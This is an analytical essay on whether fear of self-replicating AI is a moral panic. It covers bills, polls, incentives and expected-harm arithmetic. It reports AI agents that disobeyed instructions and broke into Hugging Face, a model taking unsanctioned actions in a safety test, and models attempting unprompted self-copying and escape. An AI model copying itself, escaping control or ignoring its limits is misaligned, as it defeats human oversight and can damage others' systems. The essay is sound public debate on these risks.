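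Most of the anger, however, is directed at AI's makers. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promised to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Sherman's office blames "Silicon Valley billionaires" for neglecting the problem. The Sanders bill would also punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with forced dissolution. Security specialists who regard AI worms as another kind of malware blame only whoever might release one.

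AI companies are unusual folk devils because they can defend themselves. They employ lobbyists and their chief executives meet presidents, whereas the mods and rockers could not answer the newspapers. This is closer to the pattern Ungar described for nuclear power, in which a suspicious public turns on powerful institutions. Even more unusually, some people at these companies have joined in raising the alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July letter. Several AI company employees went further and endorsed the Sanders bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

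Whether there is consensus depends on the claim. A Fox News poll in January found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, while 33% thought the pace was about right. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, agree on very little else, but both have campaigned against data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). There is no agreement on what to do. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes President Trump telling the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." The Los Angeles Times considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even experts commenting on the same self-copying experiment disagree about how much it matters.

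Volatility is hard to judge so soon. Gallup's figures on jobs rose from 75% to 79% over three surveys, with a small dip in between, rather than surging and collapsing as they would in a panic. News about replication has come in bursts, but each burst followed a new study. The bills came about two months after the summer's incidents. A collapse in attention in 2027 would look like the volatility of a panic, but it would be a mistake if agents were still breaking into other people's systems.

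That leaves disproportionality, on which the charge of moral panic really depends.

### Too loud, too quiet or misdirected?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, called the fear of AI a moral panic in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argued that AI is code that people build, own and control, that it has none of the drives that living things evolved, and that predictions of a machine turning on humanity are not testable. Adam Thierer has also applied his account of "technopanics" to AI. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that well-funded organisations have turned the fear into a campaign.

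Those who call the alarm a moral panic have a better case on replication than their opponents usually admit. The fear is older than any evidence for it, since novelists were describing unkillable programs in the 1970s. Nobody has documented a model spreading by itself outside a laboratory, and the experiments in which models tried to copy themselves unasked depended on situations that researchers had designed. Events have since weakened Andreessen's argument about control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI but disobeyed its instructions, and they needed no evolved drives to do so, just as a computer worm needs none to spread. The fear is also now partly testable, because researchers measure how often agents manage to copy themselves and how often they try to without being told.

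Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade thinks people should worry more. He told *The Guardian*, as Futurism reported, that a rogue AI would soon be able to take its own weights and "copy itself to thousands of computers around the world". The argument for acting early is that people would get evidence of a successful escape only once the copies existed, when it was too late to use it. Meanwhile, models have improved quickly on Palisade's test. Cotra adds that agents that set out to deceive people might leave much less evidence than the July attackers did, so she is not sure there will be another warning as clear.

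Jamieson O'Reilly replied to Ladish that the copies would be far too conspicuous. He told *The Guardian* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be like walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. This is a good reply for well-monitored companies, but many organisations take days to notice an intruder. Ladish gave no date or probability for his own forecast, so "rapidly approaching" can't be proved wrong. Cotra's forecast about rogue deployments can be tested, because it covers six months and runs to the end of February 2027. If METR or anyone else finds that leading agents are still incapable of a rogue deployment by then, she will have been too pessimistic.

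A third group thinks the concern is real but misdirected. Jeff Watkins told Live Science that self-replicating AI is probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords, attacks through suppliers and the ordinary exploitation of software flaws, though he called it a warning of where those threats are going. Money and attention are limited, and a hospital that spends its security budget preparing for a rogue superintelligence while running unpatched Windows remains exposed to attacks like WannaCry.

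Few hospitals are doing that, and the polls suggest that the public already worries more about nearer problems. The choice is also less stark than Watkins suggests. The Toronto worm was both self-replicating and a case of people using AI, and anyone who fears criminals with AI agents should want to know whether those agents can spread. The precautions overlap heavily too, because removing unnecessary connections between machines and changing stolen passwords would hinder both human intruders and worms. Watkins's argument is strongest against proposals that do nothing about ordinary break-ins, such as rules that apply only to superintelligence.

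### Who gains from the alarm, and who from dismissing it

The most common suspicion is that AI companies talk up the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. O'Shaughnessy (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that OpenAI advertised future systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". When Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026 that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release, Futurism called the announcement "fearmongering-as-hype". Later events did not support this charge very well, since a newer Mythos model took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's test that summer.

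Anthropic and OpenAI have a subtler commercial interest in rules about copying, because they make their money from closed models. An open-weight model can copy itself much more easily than a closed one, since anyone can give it access to its own weights. A law against models that can copy themselves would therefore most affect companies that give their weights away.

Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed a letter that summer defending open weights. Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and repeated his concern that people could misuse models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. A company may sincerely fear a danger and also benefit from the rules against it.

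Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than statements. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its own model training. A pause costs a company money when it is racing competitors. The AI workers who endorsed the Sanders bill supported a measure that could abolish their jobs. Signatories of the July letter risked less, since it asked for tools that might never be used and would also bind competitors. One count quoted by thezvi found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed within a day, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind division.

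Campaigners need donors, and an alarming result brings attention to the group that publishes it. Palisade's director warns of unstoppable AI, and the group's study found something that seems to fit that warning. But the study also reports the agents' refusals, the planted flaws and the missing firewalls, which a sceptic would cite. Politicians gain from the alarm too, and the Los Angeles Times described possible 2028 presidential candidates hurrying out plans for AI.

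The people who dismiss the alarm have interests of their own. Andreessen's investments would lose value under strict regulation, and a president who has promised an AI boom has little reason to dwell on its dangers. The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, opposes the Sanders bill, arguing that better AI would bring medical breakthroughs and lower costs. Losing those benefits would be a real drawback of a ban, whoever points it out. Since every side has something to gain, we can't settle the question by looking at who benefits. The theory that elites engineer panics fits this case particularly badly, because the most powerful politician in the country dismisses the alarm.

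### An expected-harm example

Judging whether the alarm is disproportionate requires estimates of harm, and some exist for past cyber catastrophes. Johansmeyer put their total cost from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion, or about $12.1 billion a year. A future AI outbreak that would cost $1 trillion would match that average in expected harm if its yearly probability were about 1.2% ($12.1 billion divided by $1 trillion). The $1 trillion figure and all probabilities here are illustrative.

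| Yearly probability | Expected harm per year | Compared with the past average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | less than 1% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 8% |
| 1.2% | $12 billion | about the same |
| 5% | $50 billion | about four times |

The benchmark is uncertain. If the lower estimates for the email worms of the early 2000s are right, the past average was closer to $6 billion a year, and the break-even probability falls to about 0.6%. The lack of a trillion-dollar outbreak so far also doesn't rule out the probabilities in the middle of the table. At 1.2% a year, there is about a 72% chance of going 27 years without one, and for most of those years no AI could have caused one.

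Splitting the probability into steps makes it easier to argue about. For example, there might be a 10% chance in a given year that somebody releases a capable self-copying AI or that one escapes, a 10% chance that it then outruns the defenders, and a 10% chance that an outbreak on that scale costs $1 trillion. Multiplied together, these give a probability of 0.1% and an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If each step is 25% instead, the probability rises to 1.6% and the expected harm to almost $16 billion. Two reasonable people could differ by that much at every step, and one would think the danger larger than all past outbreaks put together while the other thought it a minor addition.

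The right response depends on its cost as well as on the danger. At the lower figure of $1 billion a year in expected harm, a research programme of $5 million a year, roughly what Sherman's office has in mind, would pay for itself if it removed 0.5% of that harm. But if a pause on advanced AI delayed benefits worth $200 billion a year (also an invented figure), preventing trillion-dollar outbreaks would justify it only if they had more than a 20% chance of happening each year. Supporters of the Sanders bill therefore have to base their case on a much worse danger than worms.

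### Irreversible harm and tiny probabilities

Suppose defenders never managed to remove a self-copying AI and it cost the world $100 billion a year for 50 years. The losses would total $5 trillion, if later losses count as much as present ones, and the break-even probability would drop from 1.2% to 0.24%. Precautions would also have to come earlier. After NotPetya, companies could rebuild their networks and do better next time, but if a first failure would be permanent, people have to act before there is an example to learn from.

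Human extinction is the extreme case of the same calculation. At $1 million per life, far less than American regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. An annual extinction risk of about 1 in 660,000 would then carry an expected yearly loss equal to the average yearly cost of all past cyber catastrophes.

Many readers will rightly stop trusting the arithmetic here, because no evidence could show whether the chance is 1 in 660,000 or a thousand times smaller. The expected harm is $12 billion a year at the first figure and $12 million at the second. People could also justify a bigger budget just by imagining a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. The stranger can always name a reward large enough to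 make up for how unlikely the man thinks he is to receive it.

The same trick can also justify the opposite conclusion, which is a reason to distrust it. Someone could claim a ban on advanced AI has a 1-in-660,000 chance of preventing the invention that would have saved humanity from a plague. If both sides may use probabilities that no evidence supports, the result depends on what each side can imagine. A probability should count only to the extent that evidence supports each step behind it. There is now good evidence that AI agents can break into poorly secured machines and copy themselves, some evidence that they ignore limits, and very little evidence about how an outbreak would lead to deaths.

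Many people who fear AI would answer that their probabilities are not tiny. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 10–25% from Amodei, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks it is much less likely than nuclear war. Pascal's mugging concerns tiny probabilities, so it doesn't apply to someone who sincerely believes in a 10% chance. A better objection is that little evidence supports the number. Hinton agrees, and told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "just giving you their gut feeling".

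These estimates also cover every route to disaster, such as engineered diseases or a gradual loss of control over institutions. Axios mentions replication as one step a rogue AI might take. Someone who puts the total at 10% might think self-copying accounts for half of it or almost none, and the published figures do not include that breakdown.
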